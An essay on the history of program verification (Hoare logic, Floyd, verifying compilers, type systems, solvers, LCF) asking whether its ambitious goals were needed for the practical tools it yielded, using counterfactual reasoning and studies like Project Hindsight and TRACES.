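# Were the grand ambitions of program verification necessary for its practical byproducts?

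## What program verification promised and what programmers use today

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what its authors intended. It is part of formal methods, a set of mathematical techniques for specifying software or hardware and checking it against the specification. A specification states precisely what a program must do. Most programmers rely instead on testing, running the program on chosen inputs and looking at the results. Each test covers one input, whereas a proof covers every input the specification permits, including those nobody thought to try.

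In the Collège de France lecture *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces program verification to three texts: Alan Turing's *Checking a large routine* from 1949, a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd, and a 1969 paper by Tony Hoare. Hoare's paper is the easiest to start with because his notation fits on one line.

### What a proof of correctness involves

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare wrote P{Q}R to mean that if condition P holds before program Q starts, condition R will hold when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R is the postcondition, and together they make up the specification.

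The basic rule concerns assignment, the instruction that gives a variable a new value. If R must hold after the instruction x := f, which sets x to the value of f, then R with every x replaced by f must hold before it. For example, if x > 10 has to hold after x := x + 1, then x + 1 > 10 has to hold before it. The rule works backwards from the required result and uses only substitution.

Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program first sets r to x and q to 0. Then, for as long as y ≤ r, it repeats two lines:

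```
r := r − y
q := 1 + q
```

When the loop stops, q is the quotient and r the remainder. With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) through (12, 1) and (7, 2) to (2, 3). At every stage x = r + y × q holds: 17 is 12 + 5, then 7 + 10, then 2 + 15. A condition that stays true after each pass through a loop is called a loop invariant. This example checks only one pair of numbers, so the proof has to show that the two lines preserve the invariant for all numbers.

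The argument starts from the end. After the second line, x = r + y × q must hold. Writing 1 + q for q gives the condition between the two lines, x = r + y × (1 + q). Writing r − y for r in that formula gives the condition before the first line, x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q). At that point two facts are available: the invariant held when the pass began, and y ≤ r, or the program would have left the loop. What remains to prove is this:

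```
if x = r + y × q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q)
```

Multiplying out the last expression gives (r − y) + y + y × q. The −y and +y cancel, leaving r + y × q, which equals x by assumption. This step needs y ≤ r because Hoare's numbers are non-negative integers, and r − y would otherwise be negative. Researchers call a formula of this kind a verification condition. It contains only arithmetic and logic, with no program code, so a machine that proves formulas can do the rest.

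Each pass through the loop preserves the invariant, so the invariant holds after any number of passes. When the loop ends, its test has failed, so r < y also holds. Together, these two facts imply that q and r are the quotient and remainder. A student could write this program in a minute, but Hoare's complete proof takes twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious".

The example also shows two ways a valid proof can establish less than it seems to. If the specification had required only x = r + y × q, a program that just set r to x and q to 0 would have satisfied it without dividing anything. The theorem also holds when y is 0, even though the loop then never ends, because P{Q}R covers only runs that finish. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) had already shown how to prove that a program finishes, by finding a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever.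 In the division program, r is such a quantity, provided the precondition requires y to be greater than 0.

A proof of full correctness shows that a program does everything its specification demands on every permitted input. For the division program, that means proving both halves of the postcondition, and termination, for every x and every positive y. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such proofs from analyses that look only for particular faults, such as deadlock or memory overflow. It also notes that no tool can prove or disprove the correctness of every program in finite time. In practice, somebody has to help the tool, for instance by supplying the loop invariant, and adjust the program, the specification or the proof each time an attempt fails.

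### The ambition, from 1967 to 2003

Floyd wanted a rigorous standard for proofs about programs, and he saw that a computer might do much of the work. The programmer would attach conditions to the entrances of a program and to one point in each innermost loop. A "verifying program" would then fill in the remaining conditions and try to prove them all mechanically. In his first footnote, Floyd acknowledges support from the Advanced Research Projects Agency of the US Department of Defense.

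Hoare promised more in a paper two years later. He wrote that once a program, its compiler (the software that translates it into machine instructions) and the computer's hardware had been mathematically proved correct, people could rely on the results with "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". His case was largely economic. Testing often took more than half the time of a programming project, and at realistic prices for machine time, removing errors accounted for two thirds of the cost or more. Errors found after delivery could cost even more, and his examples of the worst consequences included a lost spacecraft and a world war. Proofs would also document what each part of a program was for and expose any hidden dependence on one make of machine.

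He thought proofs of nontrivial programs would not become common until much more powerful techniques existed, and would not be easy even then. His rules left out arrays, files, subroutines and parallel execution, among other things, and he expected real difficulty with pointers, which are variables that hold the memory addresses of other data. Readers in 1969 therefore had good reason to expect the work to take decades.

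A verifying compiler would check by mathematical reasoning that a program is correct before it runs. In 2003, Hoare's *The Verifying Compiler* listed the idea among the past challenges of computer science with the note "abandoned in 1970s", and proposed taking it up again. Hoare blamed the earlier failure mainly on machines that were too weak to find proofs, and added that software at the time was short-lived, had a small market and was usually secret. A grand challenge of this kind might take a thousand person-years of research over ten years or more. It would succeed when a verifying compiler had been tried on millions of lines of open-source code and had become a standard part of some widely used set of programming tools. Hoare (2005), in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, allowed fifteen more years, so that the challenge would be met fifty years after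 Jim King proposed it.

The revived goal was less demanding than the original. In 1969 the goal was mathematical certainty from the program down to the circuits. By 2003 it was "any desired degree of confidence" in the structural soundness of a whole system, with total correctness for its more critical components, and types as well as assertions could specify what "correct" meant. What the programme can be credited with depends on which goal is used. A tool that rules out one class of error is partial progress toward the 2003 goal, but under the 1969 goal it is a byproduct, meaning a useful tool or idea that came out of a programme whose stated goal was something else.

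One of Hoare's seventeen criteria for a grand challenge was that the work should bring benefits even if the project as a whole failed. But in a one-page version of the proposal, he insisted that the hope of short-term economic or military benefit should not be the reason to start one.

### Three tools that programmers do use

The most familiar of them is the type system, a set of rules that classify the values in a program so that a machine can reject certain misuses before the program runs. The programmer declares that a function takes a whole number, or the compiler infers it. If another line passes the function a piece of text, the compiler stops and reports an error at that line. The programmer has not knowingly written a proof, and the guarantee is narrow. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne, a specialist in formal specification, gives the example of a function called tail,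 which should return a list without its first element. An ordinary type records only that the function takes a list and returns a list of the same kind, so a version that returned the list unchanged would pass. Richer types can express much more. Rust's compiler rules out a large class of memory-handling errors, and in some research languages a type can express that a list is sorted, so checking the type amounts to checking a proof.

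A static analyser is a tool that looks for errors in program text without running the program. It typically produces a list of warnings, for example that one line may divide by zero or that another may read past the end of an array. Some warnings can be false alarms, because one way to build an analyser is to discard detail deliberately. Huang and colleagues describe an analysis that keeps only whether each number is positive, negative or zero. In this analysis, the sum of two positive numbers is positive, but the sum of a positive and a negative number could be positive, negative or zero. So if a program adds 5 and −3 and then divides by the sum, the analyser has to report a possible division by zero, which is a false alarm because the sum is 2.

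The tool gives some false alarms so that it can be sound, meaning that it never passes a program containing an error of the kind it looks for. If the sign analysis gives no warning about a division, that division is safe. Type checkers make the same trade-off when they reject a program that would have run without trouble. An analyser can also give up soundness and omit warnings about doubtful cases, which gives the programmer a shorter list but misses some real errors. The choice matters commercially because somebody has to read the warnings. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, wrote of having to deal with "a flood of false alarms".

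Logic solvers are the least visible of the three, because most programmers who depend on one never use it directly. A SAT solver decides whether a formula of true/false variables can be made true. An SMT solver extends this to formulas about numbers, arrays, functions and other data. A verification tool uses the solver to search for a counterexample. For the division program, this would be values of x, y, r and q that satisfy x = r + y × q and y ≤ r but break x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q). If the solver establishes that there are none, the condition is proved. Without the condition y ≤ r, on a machine where 1 − 2 comes to 0, one counterexample is x = 1, r = 1, y = 2, q = 0. The programmer sees only a confirmation, a set of values on which the code goes wrong, or sometimes no answer before time runs out.

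According to Wayne, many tools for verifying code now rely on SMT solvers, and most of those tools come with Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. But the team behind Ironclad Apps, a set of verified programs for secure servers, found Z3 slow and unstable on formulas that multiply one variable by another, as the division example does. Small changes to their code often made a proof fail unpredictably.

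### How much software has a proof

Huang and colleagues looked for systems in actual use that have a mathematical proof of some specified property. Using a literature search and a questionnaire, they identified 65 candidates between December 2020 and October 2021 and ended with 32 systems. These include air-traffic control software in Britain, an airport shuttle at Roissy near Paris, Microsoft's Hyper-V, several cryptographic libraries, the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. The largest system for which they list functional correctness is software for the Lockheed C-130J aircraft, at 350,000 lines. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station took the most work, at 250 person-years.

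Even within this group, not every system was proved fully correct. The survey lists only security, safety or liveness properties for eight of the 32 systems (liveness means that something required eventually happens). A narrow proof can still be useful, as the web browser Quark shows. Its developers proved security properties of an 859-line kernel and allowed the other components, including a page-rendering engine of nearly a million lines, to reach the rest of the computer only through that kernel. CoCon, a system for managing academic conferences, had proofs of confidentiality for its core, but a bug in its unverified web interface made privacy violations possible. Twenty-two of the project teams depended on some unverified element.

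The survey stopped collecting data in 2021, so the count leaves out newer systems, and Huang and colleagues concede that they may have missed companies that do not publish. Neither gap is likely to change the count's order of magnitude. In the January 2026 version, they still judge formal verification "not mainstream", mainly because each project needs at least one expert. Frequent releases add work, since in principle each one must be checked again, though several teams found that this took far less effort than the first proof.

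Wayne says the obstacle is cost. Even with advanced solvers and a language designed for verification, Microsoft's IronFleet project took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of verified code, or about four lines a day. Most software can tolerate a few faults, and good tests and types make it mostly correct for much less money. He adds that most developers don't use formal methods, even in fields such as medical devices and aircraft. This is a practitioner's impression, not based on a count, but it is consistent with the survey's short list.

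Full proof, the field's goal, has reached a small number of systems, while partial checks have spread far beyond them. Admirers of the field often credit it with the partial checks, which raises two separate questions. The first is whether the ambition to prove whole programs correct funded and motivated the work that led to type systems, static analysers and solvers. That is a matter of record, and Floyd's footnote about defence money is a small part of it. The second is whether those tools would have come without that ambition, from compiler writers, chip designers or companies losing money to their own bugs. The early documents support both answers to this counterfactual question. Hoare argued in 2003 that industry was unlikely to scale up verification by itself. Yet one of his reasons for thinking the challenge had become feasible was that program analyses already existed, because compiler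 writers had needed them to make programs run faster.

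## The rival accounts and how to test them

People who argue about what verification research gave programmers often confuse four claims about the ambition of a full-correctness programme, a research effort whose stated goal was to make proofs of full correctness practical for real systems. Some claim that the ambition was necessary, so that without it there would be no static analysers or logic solvers today. Others claim only that it sped up the development of those tools. Sceptics claim either that it made no difference, because someone else would have built the tools at about the same time, or that it delayed them by drawing able people into a task that was too hard.

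The rival accounts disagree about when other people would have built the same tools without the verification programme. Suppose verification researchers released a certain tool in 1990. If other people would have released it in 2000, the programme brought it forward by ten years. If they would have released it in 1990 anyway, the programme made no difference to the date. If they would have released it in 1985 with the talent that the programme absorbed, the programme delayed it by five years. The programme was necessary only if nobody else would ever have built the tool. Evidence that verification researchers built it in 1990 is consistent with all of these possibilities. The answer may also differ from one tool to the next.

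### Hoare on early theory and failed promises

Hoare (1996) came closest to saying that the early research was necessary, though he admitted that its central prediction had failed. He wrote in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that it had been reasonable in the mid-1970s to expect unreliable components to severely limit the size of software. Professionals delivered programs with one to ten errors per thousand lines, and warnings about aircraft, weapons and nuclear power stations helped to start a large research effort, part of it devoted to proof. Twenty years later, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code, hardly any of it proved correct. Software errors explained only ten or so of the several thousand deaths that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie had linked to computers.

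Hoare credited most of the reliability to ordinary engineering: strict management and design reviews, planned testing, the steady removal of errors from products in use, and deliberate over-engineering. For example, some telephone systems ran programs that looked for implausible records and reset them to safe values. In embedded systems, such checks had raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. Surfing Complexity's later reply, also titled *How did software get so reliable without proof?*, adds the human operators who keep systems running. Hoare mentioned operators only as a source of error.

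Even so, Hoare concluded that modern practice "owes a great deal to the theoretical concepts and ideals of early research". One of his main examples was structured programming, which means writing programs with loops and conditions instead of jumps from one line to another. Programmers had once taken pride in their skill with jumps. According to Hoare, IBM's senior managers made structured programming company policy only after a theorem by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini convinced them that it would do no harm. The theorem showed that an interpreter without jumps could run any program with them, so in principle programmers could always avoid jumps. Proof rules then gave a reason to prefer structured programs, because they are straightforward to prove correct, while programs with jumps require a more complicated technique.

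These examples are better evidence of a debt to theory than to the goal of proving whole programs correct. Böhm and Jacopini published their theorem in 1966, a year before Floyd's paper, and it concerns what programs can express, not whether they are correct. Another of Hoare's examples, the local variable, which the rest of a program cannot access, appeared in the programming language Algol 60 at the start of the decade. The language's designers took the idea from the way predicate logic handles variables. The proof rules Hoare does bring in mostly explain afterwards why a practice works. He valued them for giving "objective support for a subjective judgement", and that support may well have helped a practice to spread, but this doesn't show that the practice depended on it.

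Hoare also defended the promises. He wrote that the history of science and engineering is full of "false predictions and broken promises", which seem to spur research and which researchers by then needed just to slow the decline in their funding. His example was President Nixon's campaign to cure cancer within ten years, which failed totally but contributed to the understanding on which molecular medicine rests. He argued that researchers have a duty to prepare basic understanding for whatever the future brings, and that if they have done so, nobody should blame them when the predictions that justified their funding turn out wrong. He added that businessmen and politicians make far more expensive mistakes.

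This is a reasonable rule about blame, since nobody in 1970 could have known how software would develop, but it leaves out half of the comparison when used as an argument about value. The cancer example shows that useful knowledge followed a failed campaign. To credit the campaign with that knowledge, we would also have to know when molecular biologists would have reached it on ordinary grants, and what else the money could have bought. The rule also creates a problem for funders. If researchers face no consequences for failed promises, those who make the boldest promises have an advantage, and funders can no longer judge likely results well from what researchers promise.

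### Wayne on investment and cost

Wayne gives a different history in *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (2021), from his newsletter Computer Things. He had been asked whether a "winter" in formal methods was about to end. The term comes from artificial intelligence, where industry has suddenly lost interest more than once. Wayne replied that industry had never been very interested in formal methods, and that investment was marginal until 1996 and did not fall noticeably afterwards.

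He attributes this partly to early researchers working on abstract algorithms, such as sorting, which make up a tiny share of the programs that companies write. Most commercial software has effects outside the computer, as when a payroll system pays somebody, and its correctness is a matter of degree. The first widely known success with software of this kind was the control system for line 14 of the Paris metro, finished in 1997. It took six years, 115,000 lines in a specification language called B, and two specially written compilers.

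The other part of his explanation is economic. A company weighs formal methods against other ways of making software correct, comparing how effective each is for its cost. Suppose a program contains 100 errors, and testing removes 80 of them for $10,000, while a proof removes 99 for $200,000. Testing then costs $125 per error removed, and the proof costs about $2,000. The proof removes 19 more errors than testing, at an extra $10,000 each. The operator of a metro line may gladly pay that, but the maker of a messaging app probably won't. Wayne asks whether the app's users would even prefer one that never crashes to one that crashes weekly but runs three times faster.

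The competitors were testing, code review, safer languages and object-oriented programming. Many came from people with industrial problems to solve, which Wayne thinks is why they offered better value. His view is close to the claim that the ambition made no difference, at least for most of what companies adopted. He makes an exception for solvers, calling Z3 "monumental technology" because it made verification easier and helped other people build languages with built-in checking. He does not discuss whether anyone would have built such a solver without verification in mind.

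Wayne says that he wrote from memory and grouped very different methods together, and he gives no budget figures. His "marginal" investment also seems to conflict with the "significant research effort" that Hoare describes, but Wayne is probably referring to industry spending and Hoare to research. If spending was small, verification is less likely to have changed the history of programming, but it also took little away from other work, so a few modest byproducts could have repaid the investment.

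Wayne and Hoare both describe ways the ambition could have delayed useful tools, though neither argues that it did. If Wayne is right about the early choice of problems, talented people spent years on programs that few companies needed. Hoare complained in 1996 that theorists were becoming isolated from one another and from practice. They had formed rival schools, each committed to its own notation, and short-sighted funding agencies encouraged exaggerated claims for a single technique. He also thought that practice influences theory faster than theory influences practice. If so, anything that kept theorists away from working programs slowed progress.

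### What a byproduct is worth

To weigh these accounts, one needs a common measure. The net value of a programme's byproducts is:

```
sum over all tools of (chance × years gained × yearly value) − displacement
```

The chance is the probability that the programme made the tool arrive sooner. The years gained are how much sooner the tool arrived if the programme did speed it up. The yearly value is how much more the tool is worth to its users each year than what they would have used instead. Multiplying these three quantities for each tool and adding up the results gives additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the programme. Displacement is the loss of what the same people and money would otherwise have produced.

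In the following example every number is invented.

| Tool | Chance that the programme advanced it | Years gained | Yearly value | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type checker | 20% | 2 | $500 million | $200 million |
| Logic solver | 60% | 5 | $100 million | $300 million |
| Static analyser | 50% | 3 | $200 million | $300 million |

The expected gains add up to $800 million. If the same researchers would otherwise have produced other work worth $600 million, the net value is $200 million. This result is fragile, because lowering the chance for the solver from 60 to 20 percent would reduce its expected gain to $100 million and the net value to zero. The most valuable tool in the table adds the least to the total because the programme probably had little to do with it.

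People who praise a research field usually skip most of this. Crediting the programme with the full value of the three tools over twenty years gives $16 billion, which is twenty times the expected gain. That figure would be correct only if the claim of necessity were true, meaning that the programme certainly produced all three tools and nobody else would have produced them for twenty years.

A few conventions prevent double counting. The budget is not a further cost, because displacement already covers what the money could have bought. If the programme delayed a tool, that loss counts as negative years gained and should not count again under displacement. When an analyser contains a solver, part of the analyser's value comes from the solver, and that part should count only once.

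### Evidence about a history that did not happen

Nobody can observe the world without the programme, so the chance and the years gained have to be estimated from indirect evidence. The best evidence is independent discovery by people with other aims. If a verification researcher publishes a technique and a compiler writer who has never heard of it publishes the same thing three years later, the programme brought the technique forward by about three years. If the compiler writer published first, the programme did not speed up the invention, though it may still have sped up later improvements. It is hard to establish that two discoveries were independent, because ideas also travel through students and conversation. The absence of a second discovery proves little, because people tend to drop a problem once they learn that somebody has solved it.

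It also helps to know what problem the inventor was working on. The same kind of solver is evidence for the programme's influence if it was written to prove verification conditions, and against it if it was written to check circuits. Papers and grant proposals from the time are a better guide than memoirs, in which people may give early work a purpose it acquired later. Many inventors had several purposes at once, and then we have to ask whether they would have done the work for the other purposes alone.

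Funding records are easier to find but harder to interpret. Floyd's footnote about defence money, for instance, doesn't show what the agency thought it was funding, or whether he would have written the paper on his university salary. A grant for proving programs correct is stronger evidence than a general grant to a computer science department, but the researcher might still have found another sponsor.

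If customers were asking for a tool before it existed, another supplier would probably have built it soon even if the first had not. Programmers told Hoare that they spent nearly half their time correcting errors, so companies had a strong reason to pay for anything that reduced that work. Demand is a weaker explanation when the tool comes first and its users resist it, as programmers at first resisted structured programming. The demand also has to be fairly specific, because a general wish for fewer errors, which everyone has always had, doesn't lead anyone to a particular algorithm.

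Finally, there may have been another way to get the same benefit. By resetting implausible records, the telephone engineers got much of what a proof would have given them. Such an alternative lowers the yearly value in the formula, because users without the tool would have lost only the difference between it and the next best option. It can also reduce the years gained, if work on the alternative would eventually have led to the same tool.

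### Why success stories mislead

All this evidence concerns tools that exist. A researcher who collects only such tools will commit survivorship bias, judging a kind of project only by the ones that left something behind. This bias can make ambition look fruitful even when it has no effect, as in this invented example.

| | Ambitious projects | Ordinary projects |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 100 | 100 |
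| Yielded a useful tool | 10 | 10 |
| Yielded a tool whose origin somebody wrote up | 8 | 2 |

Suppose 100 ambitious projects and 100 ordinary ones each yield ten tools. An ambitious project leaves papers, well-known founders and a goal that people remember, while an ordinary one may leave only a new feature in a compiler. Writers therefore tell the origins of eight tools from the ambitious projects and only two from the ordinary ones. A reader who collects these ten stories, all of them true, finds that eight begin with a grand ambition and wrongly concludes that ambitious projects are four times as fruitful.

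Correcting the error requires starting from the top row and listing the projects before knowing how they turned out, including the 90 ambitious ones that yielded nothing. The ordinary projects need to be listed in the same way, though that list is usually harder to compile. Collecting more stories of the same kind will not help, because about eight in ten would still begin with an ambition, even in a collection of a thousand. For verification, listing the programmes is a separate task from tracing the tools.

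### Two traces with opposite answers

In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried to settle a similar question by tracing successful technologies back to their origins. The Department of Defense wanted to know which of its research had led to better weapons. Its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapon systems and pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft.

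A team of scientists and engineers analyzed each system on paper, looking for technology that its predecessor had lacked. They asked the designers where each new element had come from, then asked the person named the same question, and so on until they reached the originator. They counted each new idea, together with the first work to test it, as one "event". The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 events.

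Most of the trails led to practical needs, which suggests that useful technology comes from engineers with a problem to solve. In 61 percent of the events, the objective was to meet the requirements of a specific system. More than 85 percent of the technological events took place after a group working on applications had defined the problem. Only 9 percent of the events that the study could classify were research rather than development. The study found very few cases in which recent basic research without a practical goal had led to better weapons, though those few were valuable. Nearly half of the advances came from assignments that the people involved considered routine.

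The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, commissioned a study in response to Hindsight's early results. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations to their sources: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). About 70 percent of the events it identified were research with no practical mission, which was most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation. On this evidence, useful technology comes from scientists who had no application in mind.

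Much of the contradiction comes from the different periods the studies covered. Hindsight counted only events after 1945, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. The TRACES history of magnetic ferrites begins with work on crystal chemistry in 1895, has the most activity in the 1930s, and ends with the first commercial computer memories in the early 1950s. Hindsight's starting date would have excluded the crystal chemistry and the work of the 1930s, leaving mainly the engineers' contributions. Hindsight concedes that nobody can use its results to judge the long-term value of undirected basic research, since many important events fell outside the period it covered.

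The studies also counted different things. Hindsight looked for what separated a new system from its predecessor, so it left out knowledge that both systems shared. Its definition of an event also favoured ideas that someone had tested in practice. TRACES had a separate category for research without a practical goal, and may have defined it generously. Weapons and civilian inventions may also have different histories. Each agency got a result that suited it, with the Department of Defense finding directed research worthwhile and the National Science Foundation finding the same of undirected research. An agency's view of what research is for can easily shape the period and definitions it chooses, so these results don't prove bad faith.

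The same thing can happen with programming tools. Hoare traced the local variable back to the quantifiers of predicate logic, which are decades older than any computer. Someone who goes back that far can credit logicians with nearly everything in a modern language, while someone who covers only the ten years before a product's release will probably credit the engineers who built it. A trace therefore needs a rule for where to stop. The counterfactual provides one, since it involves going back only as far as the programme in question and asking what would have followed without it.

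Two Hindsight teams traced the same torpedo separately. One team investigated almost 40 percent more events than the other, and its list included about 90 percent of the other team's. Both reached essentially the same breakdown by source of funds, type of organisation and cost, so the results probably did not depend much on who did the tracing. The agreement does not rule out errors common to both teams, such as the decision to begin in 1945.

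Another weakness was uneven records. The Minuteman II team noted that companies readily supplied evidence of their contributions because they stood to profit from the credit, whereas government laboratories had often lost the staff, the files or the motivation to do the same. This is a real example of the third row of the invented table. Verification researchers, who have careers to advance, write papers about where their ideas came from, while a compiler team at a company usually has less reason to write them.

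The share of the funding is an even less reliable guide. Between 1945 and 1963, the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. In proportion to spending, about 40 percent of the knowledge in the weapons would have come from the other sources, but Hindsight traced 95 percent to work that the department had supported directly or indirectly. The department cited this result as grounds for continuing to fund broad research. But an agency that funds research on missiles will naturally find its own research in missiles. If the department hadn't paid for the work, industry might have done some of it later or built the missile another way, and the 95 percent figure can't show how likely either was.

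Hindsight also had no control group and studied only systems that had succeeded. Its report defends this choice with the example of Navaho, a missile that never entered service but produced a great deal of useful technology. The argument is that if even failures are productive, studying them would reveal little about bad research management. Admirers of program verification have this kind of project in mind, one that missed its goal but left good tools behind. Tracing the origins of a later missile can lead back to Navaho, but this method can never find a failed project that left nothing, so it can't show how often an ambitious failure produces something useful.

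The department had also hoped to quantify the return from research, much as the net-value formula requires, but could not. More than 80 percent of the events were used in more than one weapon system, so the cost or value of each had to be divided among several systems. Better weapons also depended on many advances working together, which made it hard to attribute part of the gain to any one of them. Programming tools have both problems, so we can realistically expect the formula to give a rough range and a sign, positive or negative, rather than a specific sum of money.

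### Comparing funded with unfunded research

Economists have since found ways to study the counterfactual directly. They compare research areas that received different amounts of money for reasons unrelated to their promise, following them forward in time rather than working backwards from a success. They use the areas that received less money to estimate what would have happened without the programme.

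Pierre Azoulay and three co-authors did this for American medical research in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019). At the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, expert committees organised by scientific topic score grant applications, and separate institutes, organised mostly by disease, fund them. Quirks in how the rules combine scores and budgets give some research areas more money than others whose applications were about as good. The economists traced citations from patents back to the research to count the patents that the extra money led to. An additional $10 million in grants produced between two and three more patents by private companies.

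About half of those patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. This is good evidence that byproducts are common and that public money can produce more of them. It is weaker evidence about the role of ambition, because most of these grants funded ordinary projects with modest aims. If ordinary projects regularly yield byproducts, the byproducts of a grand programme support its ambition only if it yields more of them for the same money.

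Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley come closer to that comparison in *Moonshot*, a study of the space race, which is often cited as a grand goal with rich byproducts. They looked at places that received a windfall of research money when the United States set out to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, because their industries already had space-related skills. Work by NASA contractors raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing, but the effects were about as large as economists find for other kinds of government spending. The grand goal had no visible effect in these figures beyond that of the money.

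The result is limited as evidence about software. Kantor and Whalley measured manufacturing, where the benefit shows up in factory output. An algorithm can spread through a free publication to people who had no contact with the programme, and its value would hardly appear in such figures. NASA also reached its main goal, whereas the full-correctness programmes mostly did not. Still, the study rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that ambition has a special power to generate byproducts. They should be able to show more byproducts than ordinary spending would have bought.

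Verification research has no obvious counterpart to the quirks in the medical funding rules. The field was small, its researchers knew one another, and the groups with money were often the ones with the best ideas, so comparing funded and unfunded groups would mostly measure talent. But each tool has a detailed written record, including the inventor's stated purpose, the sponsor, and sometimes a second inventor who had a different aim.

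## Type systems

Algol 58, which gave types their name, came nine years before Floyd's paper on proving programs correct, so verification cannot have been necessary for types as such. But modern type systems do far more than Algol's did, and some of the additions came from a group building a tool to help prove things about programs.

### Types for compilers and simulations

An early compiler had to know whether a number was whole or had a fractional part, because the computer stored the two kinds differently and used different instructions to add them. The 1956 manual for Fortran, IBM's language for scientific calculation, distinguishes the two kinds and explains when a program may mix them. But Martini (2015), in *Several Types of Types in Programming Languages*, points out that the manual's technical word for a number's kind is "mode". The manual uses "type" only in its everyday sense,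 as in "32 types of statement".

Martini traces the technical term "type" to a 1958 meeting in Zurich, where an American and a European group designed Algol 58. Neither group's preparatory paper uses the term. The American paper divides data into integer, Boolean (true or false) and general "classes", while the report published that December uses "type declarations" for the same purpose. Martini infers that the committee wanted a collective name and took an ordinary English word. Alan Perlis, one of the American designers, said in 1978 that logic and language design had both "dipped into the English language" and come up with the same word.

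The compiler used these declarations to work out how to lay out memory and which machine operations to use. The declarations covered only simple values, which John McCarthy, the designer of Lisp, called a weakness in 1961. He proposed general ways of building new kinds of data out of old ones, such as pairing two kinds or allowing either of them. Hoare turned part of the proposal into a concrete design in 1965. His records group several named fields, and a field can hold a reference to another record. A person's record might contain a name, a year of birth and a reference to their mother's record. The declaration fixes what kind of record the reference leads to, so the compiler can check before the program runs that the mother's year of birth is a number.

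Hoare wanted records for simulations, in which a program needs counterparts of real-world objects. Ole-Johan Dahl and Kristen Nygaard built similar ideas into their language Simula at about the same time, for the same purpose. Hoare told Martini in 2014 that he had also insisted that people should be able to understand the results of any program, even a faulty one, without knowing how the machine stored its data. This concern with reliability didn't involve proof, and Hoare didn't publish his proof rules until four years after the records.

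Martini sees two senses of "type" in these episodes: a guide for the compiler, present by 1958, and a general means of modelling data, present by 1965. A third sense comes from mathematical logic, where Bertrand Russell used types to forbid formulas that led to paradoxes. Types in this sense separate safe expressions from unsafe ones, and they exclude some harmless expressions so that a mechanical procedure can do the sorting. Martini finds this sense in programming by 1968, in James Morris's doctoral thesis at MIT. Morris took inspiration from the logician Haskell Curry but did not cite Alonzo Church's 1940 paper on his theory of types. According to Martini, the logician Per Martin-Löf established an explicit and complete correspondence between proofs and typed programs only in 1979.

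Martini concludes that computing's concept of type arose largely independently of logic. The evidence is good for the compiler's types, because the preparatory papers show that the committee did not get the word from logic. Elsewhere he relies more on the absence of citations to logic, which is weaker evidence because people absorb ideas without citing them. McCarthy did cite a logic textbook by Church, and by the early 1970s most language theorists worked in the lambda calculus, Church's notation for functions. Martini presents his remarks as a basis for further investigation.

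In a footnote, Martini describes a theory of types for programs that the logician Curry presented in a 1949 memorandum for the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory, nine years before Algol 58. Curry used "type" to distinguish memory words that held instructions from those that held data, and his theory included a theorem to the effect that well-typed programs do not go wrong. Martini knows of no later programming language that the theory influenced, so engineers apparently did without it.

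Declared types and typed records both appeared before 1967, to serve compilers and simulations. Those dates and purposes matter more to whether types needed verification than independence from logic does, because people can borrow from logic without wanting to prove programs correct. That aim was not wholly absent, since McCarthy was an early advocate of it, but Dahl and Nygaard arrived at much the same idea through simulation.

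### A language in which only proof makes a theorem

The other line of descent starts with failed attempts to verify programs. In 1968 Robin Milner joined a small group in Swansea that worked on verification and automatic theorem proving. He wrote a theorem prover and gave it verification conditions generated by Floyd's method. "My theorem-prover couldn't do it," he said in an interview (Berger 2003). He also tried to prove properties of a Fortran program by a chemist, who had packed his matrices into one big array for efficiency. Any proof first had to establish which numbers belonged to which matrix. Milner came to think that a machine should help a person with proofs instead of working alone.

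He got the chance at Stanford, where in 1972 he built LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). It was a proof assistant, a program in which a person builds a proof and the machine checks every step. Dana Scott had devised its logic for reasoning about the functions that programs compute.

Milner told Berger that what had "sparked me off" on the work that led to LCF was an interest in program verification and in what programs mean, and that Scott's logic appealed to him as a logic for programs. Wayne wrote in Computer Things that LCF was "intended for research into mathematics" and that people only later applied it to ordinary code. If Wayne is right, whatever came out of LCF would owe little to verification. But one of the first exercises of Milner's group was to verify, at least in principle, a compiler for a very simple language. They had to show that translating a program and working out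 what the machine code does gives the same answer as working out what the original program means and translating that meaning.

Milner was speaking three decades later, but his description of the Stanford system from the time supports him. Quoted in Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, it gives the system's subject matter as "integers, lists and computer programs and their semantics". In *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, who extended LCF at Cambridge, recalls that by 1985 the work still contained "almost no mathematics" and no negative numbers. Wayne's remark does fit Automath, a system for checking mathematics that he named in the same sentence.

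Stanford LCF had two practical faults. It kept every step of a proof in memory, and the laboratory's computer had only about one megabyte. It also had a fixed set of proof commands, so users could not add their own. After moving to Edinburgh in 1973, Milner set out to correct both with money from Britain's Science Research Council. Users would write their own proof strategies, which he called tactics, in a programming language named ML, for "meta language".

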